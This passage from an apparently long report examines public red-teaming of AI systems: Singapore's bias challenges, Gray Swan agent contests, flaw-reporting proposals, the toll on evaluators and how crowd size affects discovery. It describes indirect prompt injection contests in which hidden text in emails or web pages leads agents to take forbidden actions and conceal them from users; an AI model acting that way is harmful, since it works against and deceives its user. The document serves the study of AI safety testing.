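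The specialists then came to Singapore for a half-day exercise. They tested four models, from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore, which they knew only by code names. Each country's team worked with three of the models, once in English and once in a regional language. The organisers told them to behave like ordinary users and not try to trick the system. Participants flagged answers they thought were biased and explained why. An annotator from each country who was fluent in the regional language judged the answers in that language, and staff affiliated with IMDA judged those in English.

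The judges accepted 408 of 829 flagged answers in English (49%) and 927 of 1,380 in the regional languages (67%). IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards against cultural bias are weaker outside English. It warns that the participants' language skills may have affected the result, and that different models did not get the same questions. Different people also judged the two sets of answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

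In December another 308 people from seven countries took part online, logging in whenever they liked over twelve days. They flagged 3,104 answers, and the judges accepted 1,887 of them. But by then the organisers had settled the categories of bias with the 54 specialists. The challenge is therefore strong evidence for asking people who know a society well, but the case it makes for asking a large number of people is much weaker.

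Singapore's second challenge, in January 2026, was smaller and less open than the online round. IMDA (2026) reports that more than 80 red teamers from 14 countries, all invited and taking part in person, tested whether AI applications would leak confidential data. Each application contained a hidden piece of text, and participants proved a leak by submitting it. The organisers could therefore confirm a leak without asking anyone to judge whether an answer was harmful, which testing for bias had required.

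### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run much larger contests on its website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The targets were AI agents, language models that can use other software to do things such as look up records or make purchases. Participants tested 22 models from eight developers without knowing which was which. Several had not yet been released.

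The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and introduced them in four weekly waves. Each scenario gave the agent simulated tools and specified a result that should never happen, such as the disclosure of another patient's medical records. The prizes totalled $171,800. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts at a government AI institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 as successes.

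*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with a narrower subject: whether malicious text in an outside source, such as an email or a web page, could make an agent act against its user without the user noticing. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes across 41 scenarios and 13 models. In most scenarios a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a second automatic judge scored whether its final answer concealed this. Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging.

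The success rates from Singapore and Gray Swan look very different, mainly because the organisers counted different things:

| Exercise | What the organisers counted | Total | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore 2024, in person | Answers that participants flagged | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Singapore 2024, online | Answers that participants flagged | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | All attempts | about 1.8 million | about 62,000 | 3% |
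| Gray Swan, published in 2026 | All attempts | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3% |
| Gray Swan, published in 2026 | Attempts submitted for judging | 67,634 | 8,648 | 13% |

Singapore's participants flagged only answers they already considered biased, while Gray Swan counted every attempt. The last two rows describe the same contest and the same 8,648 successes.

These contests have since become a regular series. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by a developer of openly available models, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty that pays participants for reporting flaws they find by attacking agents in software that companies actually use. Reflection AI calls this the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but the company is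 one of its sponsors.

Crowds' work can also be used to build automatic tests. Gray Swan has trained an attacking program, called Shade, partly on methods from its public contests. Reflection AI commissioned tests of its new model in which Shade attempted each scenario up to 200 times. IMDA planned to turn the answers from its 2024 challenge into automatic tests because human red teaming and judging took so much work. This may be one of the best uses for a crowd, since software can try what people have discovered on every new model. Organisers would still need new crowds from time to time because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, a fixed collection of attacks soon goes out of date.

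### Who chooses the harms

In nearly all these exercises, the organisers decided beforehand what would count as a harm. NIST defined the three scenarios for ARIA. Gray Swan wrote a definition of success for every scenario, and for the later contest it designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Participants could choose how to make a system fail, but they had little influence over which failures counted. This weakens the claim that crowds reveal harms developers have not imagined, and even more so the claim that crowds give the public a say.

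Singapore's organisers left one category open, for biases specific to a country, and encouraged participants to go beyond the examples from the workshops. It produced 127 of the 1,335 accepted answers in the in-person round. The judges accepted 77% of the flags in this category in the regional languages, the highest rate of any category, but only 44% in English, the lowest. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people can find faults of their own choosing when the rules allow it, at least in their own language.

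Organisers have a good reason to fix the tasks, since results are hard to score or compare if everyone is looking for something different. Feffer and colleagues write that vague instructions avoid steering people towards problems the organiser already had in mind, but can also lead to results that have little to do with real use. None of the six exercises they studied gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources. They think this combination could widen the range of risks that a crowd explores, if specialists helped to judge the results.

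### Mild tasks and severe risks

ARIA's scenarios were safe to give to strangers, so they reveal little about catastrophic risks. A model that never spoils the end of a film might still help someone make a weapon. Supporters can answer that ARIA was a pilot, and that most people are more likely to come across bad advice about food than instructions for a weapon. This is a fair defence of public testing for everyday harms, but other evaluators would still have to test for severe ones.

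Gray Swan's contests go further, because they cover harms such as unauthorised access to data and forbidden financial transactions. The organisers can let thousands of people try to cause these harms because the tools, money and medical records are all simulated. Simulation does not make dangerous knowledge safe, because if a participant gets a model to explain correctly how to spread a disease, the explanation is as dangerous in a contest as anywhere else.

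A developer can use a public contest for some risks and other methods for the rest, as Reflection AI did with Beam, its first openly released model. It entered Beam in the public bounty on hijacked agents, a risk that strangers could safely test. For biological and chemical weapons, it used its own tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and paid red teamers from the outside companies Handshake and Mercor. Those red teamers worked for 1,500 hours in total, on subjects that also included self-harm and privacy.

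### What the points and prizes reward

A prize for the number of successes gives red teamers another reason, besides lack of time, to pick the easiest harms. In 2025, Gray Swan tried to spread red teamers' effort more widely by also rewarding speed and the first success against a target, and by running several leaderboards for different strengths.

Singapore's scoring in 2024 shows how much the rules can affect a result. Participants earned three points for getting a biased answer with one question, two points with two questions and one point with three. The organisers limited each attempt to three questions because short examples are easier to turn into automatic tests. IMDA later reported that 86.1% of the accepted answers had needed only one question, and presented this as evidence of how easily the models show bias. The scoring must account for some of that figure. The three-question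 limit also ruled out harms that build up over a long conversation, such as a chatbot gradually reinforcing a user's false beliefs.

The organisers added points for variety. A participant could earn five extra points for successes in four of the five categories, and a team could earn ten for every ten distinct successes. This gave people a reason to move on after finding one easy fault, although they still lost points if a fault took several questions to expose.

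In the 2026 challenge, the first person to solve an easy task received 450 points and the first to solve a hard one received 500. The value of each task fell as more people solved it. The bonus for difficulty was so small that participants had little reason to start with the hard tasks. Only six people completed all seven tasks in both English and their regional language. A contest like this can show that a system leaks data, but a low number of solutions to a hard task may partly reflect how much effort participants put into it.

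### After someone finds a flaw

Flaws that a crowd finds can go unfixed. In March 2025, 34 researchers from computing, law, security and other fields proposed a system for reporting flaws to the people who can fix them. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They say that many independent researchers do not report what they find because they lack legal protection and a suitable place to send a report, and that others tell only one developer, although the same flaw often exists in similar systems from other companies.

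Under the proposal, the finder fills in a standard flaw report. The finder names the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, lists the policies it breaks, and adds labels that help the developer decide how urgent it is. If the flaw is a harmful answer, the finder should also report how often the model gives such answers to relevant requests, so that the developer can tell whether the flaw is common or rare. The form would be especially useful for a crowd, whose members may have no experience describing software flaws.

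People who find flaws also need legal protection from the company. Some terms of service forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection, and a company could apply these terms to honest research. The group therefore asks developers to publish rules for testers and to offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against anyone without evidence that they broke the rules. This matters most for people who come across a flaw on their own, because those in an organised contest already have permission to attack the system.

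Developers should also offer bounties for flaws, and a proper way to report them. Longpre and Appel say an email address isn't enough. They want a system that lets people report anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. They also object that existing bounties for AI systems often cover only security, and want developers to consider including other threats to safety and trustworthiness.

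The last part of the proposal is a coordination centre, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone who needs to act, possibly including the supplier of the training data, the developer of the model and the websites that distribute it. The centre would also help with the timing of publication, because if one company publishes a flaw after repairing its own system, criminals may use it against other companies that have not yet heard of it.

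Parts of this existed by late 2026. Gray Swan's bounty gives outsiders a paid and authorised way to attack agents from several developers, but it lasts three weeks and covers a single type of security flaw. Reflection AI invites reports about safety as well as security and misuse, the broader scope that the proposal recommends, but asks for them by email. September's open letter on embedded evaluators also did not include legal protection for uninvited testers.

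Gray Swan also partly acts as a coordination centre for its own contests. After the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, it gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on openly available ones, and gave the British and American government institutes the full set. A company did not automatically receive attacks that had worked on a rival's private model, even though the organisers found that some attacks worked on models from several companies. Much may therefore depend on whether the two institutes pass on what they learn. The arrangement also does not help someone who finds a flaw outside the contest.

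### "Security theater"

Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming can come close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They are criticizing the idea that red teaming answers every possible risk, whoever does it. DEF CON was only one of their six cases, and the others included private tests by developers and invited experts.

All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led a developer to withhold the model. When the model was already public, the developer often gave few details of its fixes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the fixes were good enough. The researchers also point out that outside testers may be more willing than employees to recommend stopping a release, but often have no power to stop one.

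Public events are particularly open to this criticism because publicity is part of their purpose. A company that lends its model to a well-known contest can look responsible even if it changes nothing afterwards. Companies at DEF CON risked little embarrassment because the data did not show which model had failed. Gray Swan's later contest was better in this respect because Dziemian and colleagues published a separate success rate for each named model.

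Defenders of red teaming can reply that in all six cases it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They can add that Singapore's results were meant for new tests and that Gray Swan's went straight to developers. These benefits make it unfair to call the events mere theatre. However, neither Singapore nor Gray Swan reported a rule that obliged developers to fix the flaws participants found.

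Feffer and colleagues list questions that could turn a contest from a display into a commitment to fix flaws: who is in charge of the repairs, how anyone will know whether they worked, and how the people responsible will be held accountable for them. An organiser could require written answers before accepting a company's model, and could invite participants back a few months later to check whether the same flaws remained.

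## The case for evaluators from the groups at risk

People who enter a contest to find prejudice in a chatbot need not belong to the group that the prejudice is about, but some researchers want evaluators who do. They give three reasons: members of the group know more about the harm, they have a right to help define it, and taking part gives them influence. The researchers often don't distinguish between these reasons, though each needs different evidence.

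### Knowledge, legitimacy and power

The argument from knowledge is that people who have lived with a harm recognise it where others see nothing wrong, and know which questions will reveal it. An experiment could test this by giving members of the group at risk and outsiders the same system, instructions and time, and having someone else judge what they found. If well-briefed outsiders found the same flaws, the argument would fail.

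The argument from legitimacy holds that the people who would suffer a harm should help decide what counts as one, even if they are no better at finding it. This is a moral claim, so counting the flaws they find can't settle it. Evidence can show whether people disagree about the harm and whether participants were able to change the definition. The argument is strongest where people disagree deeply. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not leak medical records, but people disagree a good deal about what makes a description of an ethnic group unfair.

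Evidence for the argument from power would have to come from what the developer does after the test, such as repairing a flaw, rewriting a policy or delaying a release because of what participants told it. Participants may also feel more in control, which has some value to them, but that feeling doesn't show that they influenced the developer.

An exercise can give evaluators a real say in defining bias without choosing them for their own experience of it. In Singapore's 2024 challenge, the 54 specialists voted on the kinds of bias to test for, but partner institutes had helped to choose them for their knowledge of a society rather than for having suffered the bias themselves.

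### Is the public protected or used?

The fullest discussion of these questions comes from Data & Society, a research institute, and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that helps communities deal with flaws in AI. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and visits to three public events, including the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, which the Alliance helped to host. They ask whether the public in such exercises is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

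The interviewees described three kinds of expertise: in AI, in a field such as medicine, and in what a particular social group finds harmful. A community-college student at DEF CON had the third kind. She asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer. A tester who didn't know the town could have asked the same question, but might not have noticed that the answer lacked specifics.

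Another interviewee was annoyed by how little organisers respect skill in testing, and asked why anyone should trust results from people picked off the street. The complaint is fair, because someone can know a harm well without knowing how to test software. At a minimum, these evaluators need training.

On legitimacy, a specialist in responsible AI objected to giving crowd workers the developer's definition of harm, because "it erases their own values". One practitioner, who said he was hard to offend, doubted that any single set of rules could satisfy everyone. Gillespie and colleagues write that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but rarely explain how they decide what is harmful. They compare this with the early days of social media, when moderators followed the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". They make this argument in an essay and did not study how red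 teams decide.

Singh and colleagues are most sceptical about whether public testing shifts power towards the public. Organisers usually invite people to test a system that a company has already built, and turn what they say into labelled data for training the next one. Outside testers rarely learned from the companies that hired them what happened to their findings. One tester could not work out whether the company had changed its filters or its content policy. A student at DEF CON liked the idea of giving the public more power, but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data".

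A specialist in AI risk who had helped to organise a public event doubted that the public wants power, saying that people don't care about design details and just want protection. That is plausible for the technical details, but someone still has to decide what people need protection from.

Singh and colleagues propose a way to give the public a say without making everyone a tester. They would start from harms that people have already suffered and ask whether the person expected to be safe, for instance because they were using the system as its rules allow, and whether the public would consider that expectation reasonable. They give the example of an Air Canada customer who relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Developers could use such cases to look for similar faults much earlier.

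### Twenty people from South Korea's regional universities

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked people to red-team chatbots for prejudice against their own group. The participants were students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which Koreans call by the derogatory word *jibangdae*. They are stereotyped as less able than graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul, and this affects them in job interviews and even marriage. Because the stereotype looks like a fair judgement of merit, the researchers expected outsiders to overlook it.

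The researchers advertised on two Korean online communities, and 117 people responded. Applicants described their bad experiences with the stereotype and filled in a questionnaire about symptoms of trauma. The researchers excluded seven who reported signs such as disturbed sleep or constant alertness, and gave them information about counselling. They chose 20 people aged 19 to 38, of whom 14 were women. Each received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour, and could stop at any time without losing pay.

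The session began with 20 minutes of training. Participants then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful stereotypes about people like them. They filled in the same psychological questionnaires before and after. They then took a break with a breathing exercise, followed by an interview and a debriefing. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress throughout.

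Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. Many based their attempts on their own lives. A private tutor, for example, drew on what older students had said about parents who hire only tutors from prestigious universities. Others used blind dates or job interviews. When an answer hurt in a familiar way, some participants kept going in that direction. Most participants also kept the researchers' optional templates open while they worked.

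The participants' judgements give some support to the argument that people from the groups at risk notice harms that others miss. They objected to 27 passages in which a chatbot described real inequality as a fact of life without criticising it. An outsider might have accepted these as accurate. But many participants classed an argument based on statistics as safe even though it upset them, because they wanted to be objective. A developer that recruits people for their experience may therefore find that they disregard that experience when they make their judgements.

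Participants who were more sensitive to bias also recorded more successes, with a correlation of 0.49. This could mean that sensitivity helps people find flaws. Since participants judged their own attempts, it could also mean that more sensitive participants counted more answers as harmful.

The study had no comparison group. Participants thought outsiders would do worse, but nobody knows whether 20 graduates of Seoul universities with the same templates would have had fewer than 52 successes. Kim and colleagues leave that comparison to future research. They cite an earlier finding that members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, but that finding is about rating conversations rather than red teaming.

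The psychological costs were substantial:

| Measure | After the session | Effect size | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Higher | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Higher | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Higher | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their own group | Lower | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | | 0.708 |

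The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A value of 1 means that the average change was as large as the typical variation between participants. The first two results are strong even for so few participants. The fall in esteem for the group is much less certain, because the researchers made ten comparisons and one borderline result among that many could easily be chance.

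Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. They described a pounding heart, shame and a fear that their future would not turn out well. One participant said a chatbot's insults are hard to dismiss because "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Refusals were sometimes a relief, but one participant, whose attempts all failed, felt ashamed of having tried to get a machine to call people like them inferior.

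The evidence for these gains comes mainly from the interviews. Participants were proud of their skill and said they had become more critical of AI. Most were willing to take part again, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short. The answers are encouraging, but participants gave them right after the session, to the team that had trained and paid them. The questionnaires also showed no increase in positive emotions or self-esteem. Kim and colleagues suggest that a sense of purpose may have protected participants' self-esteem. A 45-minute session may also be too short to change how people see themselves.

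The researchers did not follow participants up over the longer term, so the distress may have faded within hours or lasted for months. The study also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from the attack on participants' own identity, since 45 minutes of prompting a model to produce insults might make anyone feel worse. As for power, participants came to see themselves as guardians of other users, but Kim and colleagues do not report that any developer changed a model as a result.

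### What the work does to evaluators

Evaluators who are not the target of the abuse can suffer too. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. One interviewee had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk there, and then went through the findings with the team. The researchers found signs of moral injury, the distress of doing or witnessing something that violates one's own morals. People who were better at making a model misbehave could feel worse about themselves.

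The survey figures are less alarming than the interviews. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Sleep was worse among people who spent more hours a week with the material (a correlation of 0.36) and among those who worked longer without a break (0.43). Red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with the material, while 61% of all respondents spent 30 to 40 hours. Only nine respondents did any red teaming, so the results apply mainly to moderators and labellers.

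Red teaming may affect people differently from moderation, since a moderator looks at harmful material and a red teamer helps to create it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a learner in virtual reality. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The effect was weaker, though still present, when she communicated only by text, which is closer to a red teamer's situation. Red teaming does not distress everyone, however. The paper also notes that crowd workers in an early Anthropic project felt positive about their red teaming.

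Content moderators are the best-studied comparison, but even for them it is uncertain whether the work makes people unwell. Researchers assessed moderators for *I've Seen Enough* (2025) using established clinical measures and, in the American sample, diagnostic interviews. Nobody had assessed them before they took the job, so some may already have been unwell. The researchers conclude only that moderation may put some workers at higher risk, and suggest extending moderators' protections to red teamers.

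Some evaluators are exposed to more of the worst material than others. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, a red teamer described managers replacing men with women until women did all the testing for AI pornography. This is one person's account of one workplace. Gillespie and colleagues raise a similar worry that companies may expect minority employees to supply the diversity their teams lack.

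Automation may make the remaining work more distressing. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), people get the more disturbing and complicated material as software takes over routine labelling. Pendse and colleagues expect the same in red teaming, because automated attackers will handle common harms and leave people the strange and extreme ones.

### Pay and protection

Kim and colleagues say that pay should reflect emotional effort and experience of discrimination as well as time, but do not suggest a rate. Elsewhere, pay ranges from a salary to nothing. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies sometimes reward outside experts with prestige or the chance of a job. Singh and colleagues cite a *Time* investigation that found Kenyan workers earned about $2 an hour labelling data to make ChatGPT safer. An academic they interviewed found contract red teaming rewarding but did not depend on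 it for a living. The work is temporary and without benefits for people who do depend on it.

Crowd workers also get less protection than employees. They often receive little or no warning of disturbing material, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), and research on supporting people in this work has focused on full-time moderators with formal contracts.

Pendse and colleagues suggest protecting red teamers with practices from other professions. Actors who play disturbing characters have routines for leaving the role behind, and red teamers could similarly use a separate account for testing and talk afterwards about how it felt. Managers could vary assignments, as the managers of social workers sometimes do. A body like the American actors' union could bargain for recovery time and health insurance. The proposals are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red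 teamers.

Researchers have at least studied some protections among content moderators. In a study that Pendse and colleagues cite, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and so were those whose employers offered mental health services. Using the services made no significant difference, but the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek therapy, which could hide a benefit. Kim and colleagues cite research in which showing images in greyscale eased the burden on moderators without harming their judgement, while heavy blurring made risks harder to assess.

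Neither technique helps much with text. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that working from a prepared list of requests was reassuring, because someone else had thought of them. Kim and colleagues used several safeguards at once and can't say which worked. They call for randomised trials.

Offering support is not enough if people don't use it. All of Zhang's respondents had access to professional support, but only 72% had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. Gillespie and colleagues criticise the organisers of the DEF CON exercise for treating it as safe on the grounds that nobody had visited the on-call therapists. People may avoid support because of stigma or fear of what an employer will learn.

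### Who speaks for a group

The most obvious objection is that one woman on a red team can't speak for all women. Even Kim's 20 participants differed when asked how uncomfortable the *jibangdae* stereotype made them, with answers ranging from "not at all" to "very". The screening also removed people with symptoms of trauma, who may include those whom the stereotype had hurt most. Protecting participants can therefore make them less representative of the group.

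This objection barely weakens the argument from knowledge, because a person can find a real flaw without representing anyone. It weakens the argument from legitimacy much more, because that argument depends on the group having a say. Organisers can invite people who disagree with one another and record the disagreement. Singh and colleagues favour this, and warn against treating the public interest as a single thing. But the organisers still decide whom to invite, and a company could choose people who are unlikely to cause trouble.

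A group that picks its own representatives is in a stronger position. Singh and colleagues give the example of AIDS activists who had no scientific training but helped to shape government-funded research on the disease in the United States. Those activists had a movement behind them. Many groups don't, and a company with a release date is unlikely to wait for one to form.

### Consultation that changes nothing

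A company can listen to testers and then do what it had already planned. This is more likely when the testing comes after training. One of Singh's interviewees pointed out that training a large model costs millions of dollars, so a company probably won't start again because of what testers find. At best it will adjust the finished model or the filters around it.

Supporters can reply that companies should consult people earlier, while still writing the rules for a model. This is a good reply, but companies seldom do so. Supporters can also say that public exercises teach participants how AI fails, which is useful even if the company ignores them. That is true, but it does not answer the objection to the argument from power, because participants only learn something while the company gets data.

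Secrecy makes matters worse for both sides. Non-disclosure agreements are meant to protect companies, but they can also keep companies from learning about safety problems. Some of the contracted red teamers whom Singh and colleagues interviewed had chosen not to tell a company about a safety problem because they wanted to write or speak about it later, and feared that discussing it with the company would bring it under their agreement.

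Even a company that acts on complaints may get the repair wrong. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races, apparently because Google had tried to make its images of people more diverse. People who had complained that every picture of a chief executive showed a white man were not asking for that. Google might have caught the mistake by showing them the repaired system, so one round of consultation may not be enough.

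### The burden on people already harmed

Asking people to provoke an AI system into abusing them adds to the burden they already carry. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised communities to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. One of Singh's interviewees, who works on online violence against women, said that people in that field often end up testing AI systems as well. A red teamer in Zhang's study wanted diverse teams but worried about the long-term effect of repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself.

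The usual reply is that these evaluators are adults who can decide for themselves. Organisers can warn them, pay them and let them stop, and excluding them for their own good would leave the decisions to people with less at stake. Most of Kim's participants would have taken part again. This argument is persuasive for a student who is curious about AI and can leave with full pay, but less so for a crowd worker who needs the money and has had no warning, or for an employee whose manager has assigned the work.

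Organisers could also reduce the burden by changing the task. Kim and colleagues suggest counting safe answers as achievements too, so that participants can succeed without getting a chatbot to insult them. Or organisers could have other people provoke the chatbot, while members of the group help define the harm and judge a limited number of answers. This would spare members the work that most resembles taking part in the abuse. But Kim's participants thought their experience was most useful in deciding what to ask next. If they are right, a developer that leaves the red teaming to others will lose much of the knowledge for which it invited members of the group.

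## Whether more evaluators find more flaws

The case for evaluators from affected groups depends on who does the testing, while the case for open crowds depends partly on how many people do it. Up to a point, an organiser can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. If each tester independently notices a flaw with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* testers notices it is

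1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

This is the earlier formula for repeated tries at one task, with people in place of tries. Suppose that a chatbot insults a group that makes up 1% of the population, in a way that only members recognise and that half of them would notice. For a tester picked at random, *p* is then 0.005. The table compares this flaw with one that 20% of people would notice.

| Testers picked at random | Chance of finding the obvious flaw (*p* = 0.2) | Chance of finding the rare flaw (*p* = 0.005) |
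|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 5% |
| 69 | Almost 100% | 29% |
| 457 | Almost 100% | 90% |

Ten people are nearly enough to find the obvious flaw, and most additional testers would only report it again. Large numbers matter for rare flaws. A crowd of 457, the number who enrolled in NIST's online exercise in 2024, would find the insult 90% of the time. But two testers recruited from the group would find it 75% of the time, and an organiser who picks testers at random would need 277 to match that rate.

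### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that everyone who signs up does the work. If only 15% of the 457 are active, the organiser has 69 testers, and the chance of finding the insult falls from 90% to 29%.

It also assumes that testers are independent. If the two recruits are close friends who always notice the same things, their chance of finding the insult is 50% instead of 75%. Real testers tend to look in the same places. *STAR* (2024), a paper on how to steer red teamers, warns that testers who can attack whatever they like drift towards familiar or easy flaws, which produces clusters of near-identical attacks and leaves blind spots. This gets worse when the testers have similar lives. If an organiser advertises only where members of the insulted group never look, *p* is zero and no number of extra testers will help.

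Finally, the formula ignores how long people work. Suppose ten random testers work long enough that any member of the group among them would be certain to notice the insult. Their chance of finding it rises only from 5% to 10%, because most sets of ten people don't include a member. For 457 testers working that long, the chance is 99%.

Evaluators can find other flaws whatever their background. If every try has one chance in a thousand of exposing a flaw, a thousand tries have a 63% chance of exposing it, whether one person makes them all or a thousand people make one each. More tries per person can therefore substitute for more people when anyone could find the flaw, but not when only a few could.

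Even a large, diligent crowd can miss something, as the 457 testers do one time in ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. It adds that the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds of attack can all affect the results.

### Anthropic's crowd in 2022

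An early experiment by Anthropic gives some idea of how a paid crowd behaves. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, all but 17 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The workers held short conversations with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say harmful things. They could choose their own topics and decide for themselves what was harmful. At each turn the assistant gave two answers and the worker picked the worse one, which gave the worker two chances to catch a failure. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

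The assistant was really twelve models, of four types and three sizes. Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they had. The researchers wanted to know whether larger models were harder to attack. According to an automatic score of how harmful the answers were, only the models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless were harder to attack when larger. The other three types showed no clear trend.

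The workers made 38,961 attacks, or about 120 each on average. About 50 people, or 15% of the workers, made about 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The researchers also estimated how good each worker was at getting harmful answers, and found that some were particularly effective.

Paying the crowd cost at least $60,000, and the researchers estimate that engineering and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold. An organiser who has already built such a system can therefore add people fairly cheaply. If the newcomers behaved like Anthropic's workers, most would probably do little, but a few might be prolific or unusually good.

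The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues informally tested the models themselves and found a class of successful attack that was absent from the crowd's data. Nobody in the crowd tested whether the models would write harmful computer code, although the models' training data included code. The researchers thought that more specialists might have tried this, but also that they could simply have mentioned it in their instructions to the crowd.

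The result suggests that a few insiders saw what more than 300 outsiders had missed, but the experiment was not a controlled comparison of the two groups. Random assignment allowed a fair comparison between the models, but not between the employees and the crowd. The researchers do not report how many people, hours or attempts their own testing involved. They had also built the models and could look at what the crowd had already tried, whereas most crowd workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations and had reason to finish quickly. Anthropic also did not check whether the crowd had found attacks that its own staff missed.

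Some of the crowd's attacks surprised the researchers, including a small cluster about animal abuse and another that sought misinformation in subtle ways. Reviewers who sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks into 20 topics often had to choose "Other". These results support the view that people will try things missing from a prepared list of harms.

Ganguli and colleagues also mention the experts who tested DALL-E 2. These experts covered some harms that the crowd did not, such as copyright and trademark infringement. But DALL-E 2 generates images, so the difference may be due to the system rather than the testers.

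### A few people do most of the work

Later exercises had more participants, but a few people again accounted for most of the activity. In the Gray Swan contest on hijacked agents that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the top 50 of the 464 participants made up about 88% of it. The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free website where anyone can try to break AI systems in set challenges. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 400 days of its records in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. Half of the users made 18 attempts or fewer, while one made 37,698. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

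| Exercise | People | Attempts | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 | 38,961 | About 50 people made about 80% |
| Crucible, February 2024 to March 2025 | 1,674 | 214,271 | One person made 18% |
| Gray Swan, published in 2026 | 464 | 271,588 | 50 people made about 88% |

The number of participants is therefore a poor guide to how much testing an exercise involved. If Gray Swan had doubled its participants by recruiting casual visitors, the number of attempts would have risen by perhaps a tenth. Persuading the 50 most active participants to stay another week could have added more.

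The other 414 people still made about 80 attempts each on average, which may be enough to reveal a flaw that someone recognises from their own life. For flaws of that kind, a tester who makes 80 attempts may be nearly as useful as one who makes 5,000. But the contest can't show whether participants found flaws this way, because the organisers had fixed the harms in advance and none of those harms depended on a participant's background.

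The 50 most active participants accounted for about the same share of successes as of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues describe the leading participants as skilled, but these figures would look much the same if those participants were mainly persistent.

### More attempts, more successes

In the same contest, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. They didn't level off, as they would have if testers had been running out of ways to break a model. This is good evidence that more effort produces more successes, at least over several thousand attempts per model.

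The number of successful attacks is much weaker evidence that more effort finds more flaws, because the organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario. A slightly reworded attack therefore counted as a new success. For several models the curve of successes became steeper for a while, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it.

The organisers looked for this kind of reuse in a selection of 2,679 successful attacks. They found five clusters of very similar attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. The largest contained 63 attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. One person wrote all 63. Three other clusters also came from one person each, and only the fifth had several contributors.

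These results give an organiser a different reason to recruit widely. Nobody could have known before the contest which four people would write the most widely useful attacks, and a larger crowd is more likely to include such people. After the contest, though, the organiser can invite back only the best performers, much as NIST and Humane Intelligence did with their top scorers in 2024.

Some attacks succeeded partly by luck. The organisers tried each attack only once during the contest because there were so many, and when they repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed. More attempts therefore also produce more lucky successes, so a developer that receives thousands of successful attacks needs to rerun them to learn which flaws attackers can exploit reliably.

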